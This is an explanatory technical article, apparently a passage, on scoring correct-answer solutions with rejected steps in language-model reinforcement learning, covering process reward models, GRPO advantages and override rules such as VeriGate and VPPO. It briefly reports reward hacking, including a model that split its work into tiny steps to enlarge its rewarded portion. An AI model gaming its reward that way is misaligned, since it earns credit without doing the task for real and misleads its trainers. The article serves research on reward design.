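# Letting a verified correct answer override rejected reasoning steps in training

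## When the answer is right but a step was rejected

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several solutions to a problem, a scoring rule gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward solutions more likely and low-reward ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, the rule can simply compare the final result with a known answer or run the code against tests. Some developers add a separate model that grades each step. The two signals conflict when a solution reaches the right answer but contains a step that the grading model rejected.

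When a solution reaches the correct answer but contains a rejected step, the designer of the reward has to decide how to score it. An override is a rule that cancels or shrinks the penalty for the rejected step when the answer is correct. Whether an override is a good idea depends mostly on whether the step was really wrong, and neither the correct answer nor the rejection is enough to establish that.

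### Answers that a program can check

An answer check is an automatic test of the final result. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with such checks. A verification function replaces the learned reward model used in earlier methods and gives a fixed reward when the result is correct and zero otherwise.

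The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach at scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming contest problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but no part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. DeepSeek left out learned reward models, including those that grade steps, from this part of the training because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

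A model can't easily game a check of its final answer, but the check gives only one result for what may be pages of work. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that training on this result alone reinforces the incidental or spurious steps in a correct solution as much as the useful ones.

### Grading each step

A step checker, called a process reward model (PRM) in the literature, is a model that scores each reasoning step, typically between 0 and 1, based on the problem and the solution so far. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, distinguish checkers that output the score directly from those that first write a critique and then judge. A flag is a judgment that a step is wrong, or a score low enough to count as that judgment.

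The best-known early step checker came from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. They then trained a model to predict the label at the end of each step. They scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is right. Using the lowest step score instead worked nearly as well. When the checker picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem, the lowest score solved 77.6% of problems, compared with 78.2% for the product.

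For almost all of that data, the labelers stopped at the first wrong step, so the checker learned little about what comes after a mistake. The team also mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that its current checker rated highly, since those were the most informative to label. Only 14.2% of the labeled solutions ended correctly, so the checker was trained on relatively few solutions with a right answer and a doubtful step in the middle.

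The threshold for flagging a step is also a choice. When Lightman and colleagues used their large checker to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as wrong if the checker gave the negative label a probability above 20%. They set the threshold that low because the checker was slightly biased toward approving steps.

The term "process reward model" is also ambiguous. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and notes that other papers use it for a model that estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. A correct final answer is direct evidence against a low score if the score estimates the chance of success, but only indirect evidence if the score judges the step itself, since people and models sometimes make a mistake and still reach the right answer.

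Checking the final answer takes less work than grading each step and is harder to fool. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) gave two reasons for grading steps anyway, and both are still central to the debate. The first reason is precise credit. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking an attempt wrong conveys very little, whereas step labels show where the solution first went wrong. The second reason is safety. Rewarding steps encourages the model to follow "a human-approved process", while rewarding outcomes "may reward an unaligned process" and is harder to scrutinize.

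Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI also reported better accuracy, but they tested how well each kind of grader picked the best of many finished solutions and did not train the solver by reinforcement learning. Their result therefore supports using step checkers to judge finished solutions, but it doesn't show how much weight a checker's flag should carry when a model is trained against that checker.

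### Four solutions to one problem

How many games does a 64-player knockout tournament need? Each game eliminates one player, and play continues until one is left, so the answer is 63. The four solutions below each have four steps, with a step checker's score in brackets. The scores are invented.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Each round halves the field, so there are six rounds. (0.9) | The rounds have 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 games. (0.9) | These add up to 63. (0.9) | The tournament needs 63 games. (0.9) |
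| **B** | The tournament ends when one player is left. (0.9) | Each game eliminates exactly one player, so there are as many games as eliminations. (0.1) | Of the 64 players, 63 must go. (0.9) | The tournament needs 63 games. (0.9) |
| **C** | Round one has 32 games. (0.9) | That leaves 31 players with one more game each. (0.1) | 32 + 31 = 63. (0.9) | The tournament needs 63 games. (0.9) |
| **D** | Each round halves the field. (0.9) | The first three rounds have 32, 16 and 8 games, which makes 56. (0.9) | The next two have 4 and 2, which brings the total to 62. (0.9) | No games remain, so the tournament needs 62. (0.1) |

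Solution A works but is laborious. Solution B is better because it needs no list of rounds and would work just as well for 50 players or 1,000. Its second step contains the whole idea of the proof, but the checker scored that step 0.1. This is a false rejection, which means the checker flagged a valid step.

C reaches the right total by luck. Round one leaves 32 players, not 31, and they do not play one more game each. The total is right because 31 games remain, one for each player still to be knocked out, and C counts those games as players. A student who believed step 2 would conclude that the champion plays two games, when the correct number is six. C is a flawed success, which is a solution that reaches a correct final answer but relies on at least one invalid step. D is an ordinary mistake that leaves out the final.

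Cases like B and C both occur in practice. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a checker that gave a very low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base three to 23. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step among 237 that leading models wrote for hard physics questions, though in some of the 24 the answer may not have depended on the false step.

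### From rewards to advantages

A reward affects a model only after the training procedure turns it into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training makes a solution, or part of it, more or less likely. The usual procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. According to *G3PO* (2026), GRPO is often seen as having succeeded the older PPO algorithm as the most widely adopted method. PPO trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares them with one another. DeepSeek sampled 64 solutions per problem for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1.

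If the G solutions in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

When the reward covers the whole solution, all tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time) get the same advantage. Training makes the solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

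Solutions A, B, C and D form a group of four. The answer check gives them rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, dividing by the group size G as *HaPRL* (2026) does in its formula. If the reward is instead the lowest step score in each solution, the rewards are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Solution | Reward from answer check | Advantage | Reward from lowest step score | Advantage |
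|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | +0.58 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| C | 1 | +0.58 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | 0.1 | −0.58 |

Training with the answer check promotes B and C exactly as much as A, while training with the step checker pushes them down exactly as much as D, which reached a wrong answer.

Collapsing the step scores into one number throws away their location. *DeepSeekMath* also gives a version that keeps it. That version standardizes all the step scores in the group together, and then gives each token the sum of the standardized scores from its own step to the end of the solution. In the tournament group there are thirteen scores of 0.9 and three of 0.1, which become +0.48 and −2.08. The advantages come out like this:

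| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.92 | +1.44 | +0.96 | +0.48 |
| B and C | −0.64 | −1.12 | +0.96 | +0.48 |
| D | −0.64 | −1.12 | −1.60 | −2.08 |

The flag on step 2 of B penalizes the key idea of the proof. It also lowers the total for step 1, even though the checker scored that step at 0.9. Steps 3 and 4 are unaffected because each step's total counts only rewards from that step onward. So even with step-level rewards, a single false rejection can discourage sound work that came before it.

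The formula has another property that anyone designing an override needs to know about. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches nothing. If each solution has probability p of being correct, Agrawal and colleagues give the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is high for problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Suppose the group had been only A, B and C. The answer check alone would give no signal. Add a tiny penalty of 0.01 for a flag, so that the rewards are 1, 0.99 and 0.99, and the advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A penalty a hundred times larger gives the same three numbers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. (Some implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which matters only when the penalty is very small indeed.)

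Not everyone divides by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division inflates advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, only subtract the mean, which keeps a small penalty small. They skip the division because their rewards are no longer just 0 or 1 and the standard deviation could take extreme values.

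### Where the two signals disagree

An answer check and a step checker together sort solutions into four categories. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to score the quality of a model's arguments, uses a similar grid to sort its own cases.

| | No step flagged | At least one step flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Signals agree (solution A) | Signals conflict (solutions B and C) |
| **Wrong answer** | Signals conflict | Signals agree (solution D) |

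When the answer is wrong, a checker's flag on a step adds useful detail. Liu and colleagues found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions from training contained at least one correct step before the first error. If a checker can find that error, training can penalize only the steps from that error onward.

A wrong answer with no flagged step is the reverse of the conflict in B and C. D would have been an example if the checker had scored its last step at 0.9. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current checkers often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training on raw step scores may reward fluent solutions that reach wrong answers. Unlike in B and C, the designer would know to trust the answer check over the step scores, provided the reference answer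 is right, because sound steps from a correct reading of the problem would not have ended at 62.

A solution with a right answer and no flagged steps can still contain flawed reasoning, though it mostly has to be treated as safe. If the checker had scored C's second step at 0.9, C would be in the same group as A, and an override would not affect it because there would be no penalty to cancel.

Overrides affect only the remaining case, in which the answer is right but a step was flagged. Agrawal and colleagues found many correct solutions with low scores from the step checker on harder sets of problems. The designer cannot simply trust the answer check here, because it does not cover the step. B and C have the same final answer and the same four scores in the same order, so any rule that takes only those inputs must give them the same reward. Keeping the full penalty discourages B's proof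 along with C's muddled reasoning, while canceling it gives C as much reward as A. Halving the penalty halves it for both. To separate them, a person or a program has to go back and read step 2. Otherwise, the designer has to guess how many of the flagged solutions are like B and how many are like C.

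## How often a rejected step in a correct solution is really wrong

The proportions of flagged solutions like B and like C depend on three rates. A team can measure all three rates on its own data before it picks a reward rule.

Call a solution sound if its answer is correct and it relies on no invalid step, and call it flagged if the checker rejects at least one of its steps. Among solutions with correct answers, let f be the share that are flawed. Let d be the share of flawed solutions that the checker flags, and a the share of sound solutions that it flags anyway. Out of N correct solutions, f × N are flawed, and the checker flags d × f × N of those. The remaining (1 − f) × N are sound, and the checker flags a × (1 − f) × N of those. The chance that a flagged solution is flawed is the first number of flags divided by the total:

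P(flawed | flag and correct answer) = d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

The example below applies Bayes' rule to 1,000 solutions with correct answers. It uses invented rates and assumes the checker flags 80% of the solutions with flawed reasoning.

| | Flawed | Flawed and flagged | Sound | Sound but flagged | Chance that a flagged solution is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% flawed, 10% false flags | 100 | 80 | 900 | 90 | 47% |
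| 10% flawed, 40% false flags | 100 | 80 | 900 | 360 | 18% |
| 40% flawed, 10% false flags | 400 | 320 | 600 | 60 | 84% |

Suppose the model starts using methods the checker has rarely seen, and false flags rise from 10% to 40%. The checker still catches the same flawed solutions as before, but more than four out of five penalties now go to sound solutions. If instead 40% of correct solutions are flawed and false flags stay at 10%, an override mostly removes penalties from solutions like C.

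The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a solution is flawed by d/a. With 80% detection and 10% false flags, that factor is 8, so odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9. If the false-flag rate is 40% instead, the factor is only 2. If d and a are equal, a flag doesn't change the odds, however many errors the checker catches.

Two easy mistakes put the wrong numbers into the formula. The first is using an error rate per step. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, with independent mistakes, will flag 33% of sound 20-step solutions. The second is including solutions with wrong answers. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) treats a sharp drop in score from one step to the next as a flag, and reports how often the flagged solutions had wrong answers. This is a reasonable test of whether flags track failure, but it is little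 help in judging a flag on a correct solution, because solutions with wrong answers almost always contain an error and those with right answers usually don't.

### How many correct solutions are flawed

The most useful human-checked figures come from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Human experts and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro both judged the reasoning in 859 solutions with correct answers, written by two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Gemini isn't a typical step checker, since it was given each whole solution along with the standard answer, but its rejections can stand in for flags. The two sets of judgments supply every term of the formula.

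The experts found 304 of the solutions flawed, or 35%. Gemini flagged 97% of these, along with 17% of the sound ones, so 76% of its flags were right. The counts for each set of competition problems give a more varied picture:

| Problem set | Correct answers | Flawed | Sound but flagged, as a share of sound | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 14% | 18% | 47% |
| AIME | 71 | 41% | 19% | 78% |
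| AMC | 236 | 45% | 13% | 86% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 16% | 87% |

Gemini's rate of false flags is nearly the same across sets, but the share of flawed solutions varies. That difference alone makes a flag correct slightly less than half the time on MATH and fairly reliable on OlympiadBench.

Of the 388 solutions Gemini flagged, 93 were sound. Mang and colleagues conclude from its 98.1% precision that it makes very few spurious accusations, but this doesn't follow, because the 98.1% is the share of solutions Gemini passed that were sound.

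The open step checker ReasonFlux-PRM-7B did much worse than Gemini. In a separate comparison, it reached an F1 score of 0.38 at detecting flawed successes, while Gemini's flags in the table work out to 0.85, though the two tests may not have used the same solutions. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of flawed solutions caught, and a perfect checker scores 1.

The 35% also depends on a strict definition of a flaw. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flawed solutions into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was neglecting a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Another 15 contained errors that didn't affect the answer.

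Two of their examples show how different "flawed" solutions can be. The problem describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. One solution treated each reflection or shift as a full round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because two rounds return any point to where it was, which makes it a flawed success like C. The other solution proved that two rounds cancel out, concluded correctly that six do too, and then made an arithmetic slip while double-checking. If a solution counts as flawed only when its answer relies on the invalid step, this second one is sound.

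Bad reasoning should rarely lead to a correct answer in mathematics, because there are so many possible wrong answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives this explanation for its finding that mismatches between answer and reasoning were "extremely low" on MATH-500 for every model tested. When the task was instead to pick the better of two responses, which is much easier to guess, one small model gave a correct verdict with a flawed critique 44% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Pro did so 26% of the time.

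The problem with this explanation is that a model may be able to produce the correct answer without reasoning. Mang and colleagues had their model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% for problems with "Miracle Steps", where the correct result appears without justification after a derivation that doesn't lead to it, compared with 63% for problems where the model reached the correct answer through other kinds of flawed reasoning. They suspect the model memorized answers during pretraining, but their evidence is a correlation. Whatever the cause, a large answer space offers less protection against flawed solutions with correct answers than it seems to, at least on well-known problems.

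Other estimates vary widely:

- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26% of correct responses in 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had flawed reasoning, with Claude as the judge.
- *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found flaws in 57.7% of the solutions it sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a public training set.
- Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, estimated that at least 7.0% of 674,000 answer-checked solutions in another training set contained errors in the reasoning.

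Averaging these numbers makes no sense because the solutions came from different models and the judges applied different standards. A developer who took a base rate from the literature could choose almost anything between 7% and 58%. The 24 cases that Yeadon and colleagues report among 237 physics solutions by leading models would give a rate of about 10%.

Stronger models can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model rested on flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of September 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These are not base rates, because the questions were selected for producing flawed reasoning. The annotators noted that o4-mini wrote so tersely that its reasoning was hard to assess.

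The base rate can also change during training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the share of solutions with correct final answers that contained reasoning errors from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. If a checker caught 80% of flawed solutions and flagged 10% of sound ones, its flags on solutions with correct answers would be right 57% of the time at the 14.0% base rate, but only 22% of the time at 3.4%. The same checker's flags therefore become less reliable as a model's reasoning improves, and a penalty that made sense early in training may mostly hit sound solutions by the end.

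### How many sound solutions get flagged

Agrawal and colleagues found their low-scoring correct solutions by multiplying the step scores in each solution and plotting the products separately for right and wrong answers on three sets of problems. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on OlympiadBench, and least well on DAPO-MATH-17k. This pattern is part of their case for using the checker only when every solution in a group has failed.

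The plots suggest that false flags are more common on hard problems, but they don't establish it. "Correct" refers only to the answer, so some of the low-scoring solutions may contain real errors and deserve their scores. Multiplying the step scores also lowers the scores of longer solutions, which harder problems tend to need. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with 5 steps gets 0.77 and one with 20 steps gets 0.36, even though the checker rejected no step in either.

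A cleaner test uses solutions that people have already confirmed step by step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran one on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the first wrong step of each solution or found none. They trained step checkers on three kinds of labels. Subtracting their acceptance rates from 100% gives the share of fully correct solutions that each checker flagged:

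| Source of the training labels | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.7% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| A large language model acting as judge | 1.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Sampled continuations | 8.8% | 28.1% | 58.7% | 45.6% |

A checker trained on human labels raises false flags about three times as often on olympiad problems as on grade-school problems. One trained on labels from sampled continuations rejects more than half of the sound solutions on OlympiadBench.

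To label a step for training the checker, a model tries to finish the solution from that point several times, typically eight. In the common version, the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. This works quite well on easy problems. On hard ones, all eight attempts can fail from a valid step, and the checker then learns to reject steps like it. Such a checker predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, so a correct final answer is direct evidence against its rejection of a step.

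These false-flag rates limit how much a flag can raise the chance that a correct solution is flawed. At a rate of 58.7%, a flag would multiply the odds of a flaw by only 1.7, even if the checker caught every flawed solution. If 10% of correct solutions were flawed, a flag would then raise the chance of a flaw to at most 16%. At 12.7%, the rate for the checker trained on human labels, a flag would raise it to at most 47%.

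The checker trained on a judge model's labels has the lowest rate of false flags in the table partly because it flags less, so the low rate alone doesn't make it the best checker. On OlympiadBench solutions that did contain an error, it located the first wrong step 24.7% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the checker trained on human labels.

A much bigger checker model also wrongly rejects more sound solutions when the problems are harder. Wu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-0528 on the same benchmark with reference answers supplied. It wrongly rejected 1.0% of sound solutions on GSM8K and 17.8% on Omni-MATH.

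*Beyond Correctness* ranks correct solutions by a step checker's scores and drops the lower half. This removed 66% of the flawed solutions. Since 26% of the correct solutions were flawed before filtering, these figures imply that only about 35% of the dropped solutions were flawed. Some of the sound solutions were dropped because the quota is fixed. When 26% of solutions are flawed and the filter drops 50%, even a perfect ranking would drop nearly as many sound solutions as flawed ones.

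Flags can be much more reliable than that if the checker raises them sparingly. Wu and colleagues ran their verifier eight times on each solution and flagged it only if at least six runs reported an error, which gave 53,700 flags out of 674,000 solutions. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed with 44 of the flags, or 88%, though with a sample of 50 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. If 12% of the flags were false, the verifier flagged only about 1% of the sound solutions, so its flags could be mostly right even when few solutions were flawed. Because it required six runs to report an error, the verifier may have missed many errors, and the review didn't measure how many.

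None of these results separates solutions that use an unusual method from solutions that are simply hard. The closest is a small part of *PRMBench*, a benchmark for step checkers. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model, QwQ, write multiple solutions to the same problems and kept 165 correct ones. Open step checkers averaged 95.3 out of 100 on these, close to the human score of 96.2. Math-Shepherd, whose training labels came from sampled continuations, scored lowest, at 86.1.

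This result is mildly reassuring about ordinary variety in solutions, but it doesn't test unconventional reasoning. One model wrote all 165 solutions, and the selection didn't favor rare methods. The solutions also contain no errors, so a checker can score well by approving everything. MetaMath-13B, a language model prompted to act as a critic, scored 99.5 on this part and 49.4 on the whole benchmark.

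No published study appears to measure how often checkers reject valid but unconventional steps. That would require pairs of expert-confirmed solutions to the same problem, one using a common method and the other a rare one. Without such a study, the 40% false-flag rate in the first table is a guess at a bad case. The guess is plausible because checkers have exceeded that rate on hard problems, but results on hard problems may not carry over to unfamiliar methods.

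### Steps that the solution later corrects

Besides valid steps and errors that undermine the solution, a checker can flag steps that are wrong when written but corrected afterwards. Models that reason at length produce such steps. Suppose a solution to the tournament problem says that round one leaves 31 players, then corrects this to 64 − 32 = 32 and continues from there. A checker that rejects the first statement is correct, so counting the flag as a false rejection would understate the checker's accuracy. But the final answer doesn't rely on the error, so counting the solution as a flawed success would overstate f.

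Before OPV, the verifier from Wu and colleagues, checks a solution, another model condenses the full reasoning into a short series of steps, leaving out failed attempts and abandoned assumptions. OPV then looks for the first wrong step in this summary. Its instructions are to treat a step as correct if a later revision fixes it, and to consider only the last revision if there are several. A solution with more than one approach passes if its final conclusions are correct and at least one approach is sound.

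The human experts who labeled OPV's training data did not count "flawed but tolerable" steps as errors, meaning steps that someone could easily repair in two or three sentences. Mang and colleagues also allowed some flaws, telling Gemini to ignore errors that the solution itself corrects, but they counted imprecise steps and missing preconditions as errors. This difference may account for some of the gap between their 35% and OPV's 7%.

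Summarizing can introduce gaps into a correct solution, which caused two of the six flags that the experts overturned in the OPV review. Summarizing can presumably also hide real gaps. OPV's summarizing instructions require a solution with no logical gaps but forbid new content, and a model that prioritizes the first requirement could fix a broken argument before the verifier sees it.

Most step checkers used in training are given only the text so far, so they can't take later corrections into account. This makes the final answer more informative to a designer, because a solution that ends correctly is more likely to have fixed its mistakes. Whether to apply a small penalty for a mistake that was later corrected is a separate question. A full penalty would make the model less likely to try an idea and then abandon it, which is often how it reaches the answer.

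### Whether wrongly accepted steps do more damage

A designer who knows how often flags are right must still decide whether it is worse to penalize a sound step or reward a wrong one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that rewarding wrong steps is far worse, and supports this with a theorem. It also introduces PRISM, a method for training checkers to accept fewer wrong steps.

The theorem concerns a setting in which a model writes N solutions and a checker, which can only accept or reject, picks one. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, α the share of wrong ones that the checker accepts, and β the share of right ones that it rejects. If the checker never rejects a right solution, then as N grows the chance of picking a right one approaches

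p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

which is below 1 whenever α is above zero. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the chance levels off at 45%, and no amount of further sampling helps. If instead the checker never accepts a wrong solution, the chance of picking a right one is approximately

1 − (1 − p × (1 − β))^N

which approaches 1 as long as β is below 1. A checker that rejects half of the right solutions still gets to 65% with 10 samples and 99.5% with 50. False rejections therefore only slow the search down.

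This reasoning holds if all correct solutions are interchangeable, but they aren't when the aim is to learn a new method. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method in 90% of its correct solutions and by a new one in the other 10%. The checker wrongly rejects 10% of the familiar solutions and 90% of the new ones. Of the correct solutions it accepts, 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 1.2%, use the new method, and sampling more doesn't change that percentage. If the checker always rejects the new method, the share is zero, but accuracy doesn't reveal the loss because the chance of picking a right answer still approaches 1 with more sampling.

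Reinforcement learning makes this worse. The theorem assumes a fixed model, so the only consequence of rejecting a solution is another try. In training, a rejected solution can get a negative advantage, as B did, so the extra samples that were supposed to make up for false rejections use the new method less and less often.

An answer check also changes the other half of the argument. In the theorem, wrong acceptances cap accuracy because the checker may pick a solution with a wrong answer. An override applies only when the answer is known to be right, so a wrong acceptance lets through a solution with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, and the harm depends on what the model learns from it.

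PRISM, which concentrates on wrong acceptances, cut the share of wrong steps that the checker accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps that it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Part of the method trains the checker to rank a later step from the same solution below the proper next step. The later step may be entirely valid, such as the root of a quadratic equation written down before the simplification. A checker trained this way could plausibly reject a legitimate shortcut as premature. The checker's score on PRMBench's varied correct solutions fell only from 99.7 to 98.7, which is some evidence against a drastic effect, but those solutions were not chosen for being unusual.

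Before PRISM, the checker flagged 30.7% of wrong steps and 4.3% of right ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of an error by about 7. After PRISM, it flagged 52.9% of wrong steps and 12.7% of right ones, so a flag multiplied the odds by about 4. If one step in ten is wrong, the chance that a flagged step is wrong drops from 44% to 32%. The retrained checker catches many more errors, but each flag is a weaker reason to penalize a solution that reached the right answer.

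## Reward rules that let a correct answer cancel or shrink a step penalty

When many of the flags on correct solutions are false, a designer can give flags less weight in solutions that pass the answer check. Published rules range from ignoring those flags to applying the full penalty and relying on the answer reward to outweigh it.

In the tournament group, B gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as D, when the step checker's lowest score is the only reward. B's advantage is +0.58 when the answer check is the only reward. The answer check works without a step checker, so an override is worth having only if the step checker adds something to the answer check.

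### Using the checker only on failures

The strongest overrides cancel the penalty completely. In VeriGate, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, the fate of a flag depends on the whole group:

- If some solutions are right and some are wrong, training uses the answer check alone.
- If all the solutions are wrong, training uses the step scores.
- If all the solutions are right, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

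The tournament group is mixed, so VeriGate gives B and C +0.58 and D −1.73, exactly as the answer check does.

The step checker still influences training considerably, because the model often finds no correct solution to a hard problem. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the MATH dataset using only the answer check, every sampled solution failed on 45.6% of the problems at the start and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

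For a group of failures, VeriGate adds up the raw step scores r from each step j to the last step S, and then standardizes these totals across all the steps in the group:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

A_j = (c_j − mean(c)) / std(c)

The step-level method in *DeepSeekMath* standardizes the step scores and then adds them, whereas VeriGate adds each step's score to those of the later steps and then standardizes the totals. Suppose every solution in a failed group has four steps and every step scores 0.9. The DeepSeekMath method gives no signal. VeriGate's totals are 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, which become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training promotes early steps and discourages late ones although the checker rated them equally. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting all the totals by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. The proof doesn't cover a checker that inflates every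 step score equally, because this raises the totals of early steps more than those of late ones.

Their main experiment trained the 1.5B model with several versions of the reward. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 39.8 | 71.1 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores only | 14.2 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of step scores, only when all solutions fail | 39.6 | 71.0 | 25.3 |
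| VeriGate without its gate | 34.0 | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate | 41.6 | 72.1 | 27.7 |

Adding the gate to the checker-only reward raised accuracy from 14.2% to 39.6% on MATH-500 and from 31.2% to 71.0% on GSM8K. These gains only return the model to the accuracy it would have reached with the answer check alone, so on these two benchmarks the gate mostly prevents damage. A corrected version of GRPO that also used only the answer check beat VeriGate on MATH-500, reaching 44.4%.

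The AMC result is better evidence that the checker adds something. It also accounts for most of the roughly 20% improvement in average accuracy that the paper claims for VeriGate at this size. The 20% figure matches the average of the relative gains on six benchmarks, including an 84% gain on AMC. Average accuracy itself rose from 24.8% to 27.8%.

The damage was also much smaller in a larger model. At 7B, training on step scores alone gave 61.0% on MATH-500, compared with 61.7% for the answer check and 62.3% for VeriGate. Size may not be the only reason. The 7B run updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which could have limited how far the model shifted toward outputs the checker scores highly.

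Liu and colleagues also give every correct solution its full reward, but they use the checker on every failed solution, including those in mixed groups. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses the checker only to locate the first error, defined as the first step that scores below 0.8. Every token of a correct solution gets a value of 1, tokens before the first error in a failed solution get 0.5, and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group mean, computed by averaging the token values within each solution and then averaging across solutions.

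For the worked examples, assume that all steps are equally long. In D, the checker flags only step 4, so the first three steps get 0.5 and the solution averages 0.375. The group mean is 0.84, which produces these advantages:

| | Steps 1 to 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| D | −0.34 | −0.84 |

VPPO still discourages D's sound steps, though less than its mistake, because 0.5 is below the mean of a group that mostly succeeded. For models that had already been instruction-tuned, Liu and colleagues found it better to keep the advantage of the rewarded steps from falling below zero.

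In the VPPO paper's tests, the method averaged 35.4% over eight benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, against 33.7% for GRPO. With the 8B base model it scored 38.0% against 36.6%, and with an instruction-trained 4B model 44.8% against 42.9%. The gains are modest but consistent, and the checker added only about 10% to the time per training step.

The location of the error seems to matter. Liu and colleagues also tested a rule that gives correct solutions the full reward and failed ones a single score based on how many steps came before the error. This rule did worse than GRPO on both base models, at 32.4% and 35.0%. So canceling the penalty in correct solutions doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the result also depends on how the rule scores failed ones.

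An earlier version of VPPO rewarded every token before the first error, and the model learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text into the rewarded part. The final version stops the reward n tokens before the first error, where n is the number of tokens in the problem statement. (The figures for D leave out this cut.) An override therefore still allows reward hacking, but only in solutions where the checker's verdict affects the reward.

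Liu and colleagues argue that failed solutions are worth saving because a good beginning often leads to a correct answer. On 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from a sound beginning that the checker had extracted. Some of these successes may have come from the extra sampling, because the model got 32 new attempts from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per problem.

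### Reducing the cost of a flag

VeriGate and VPPO give C as much credit as A. A partial override keeps some difference in credit between A and C, but also between A and B.

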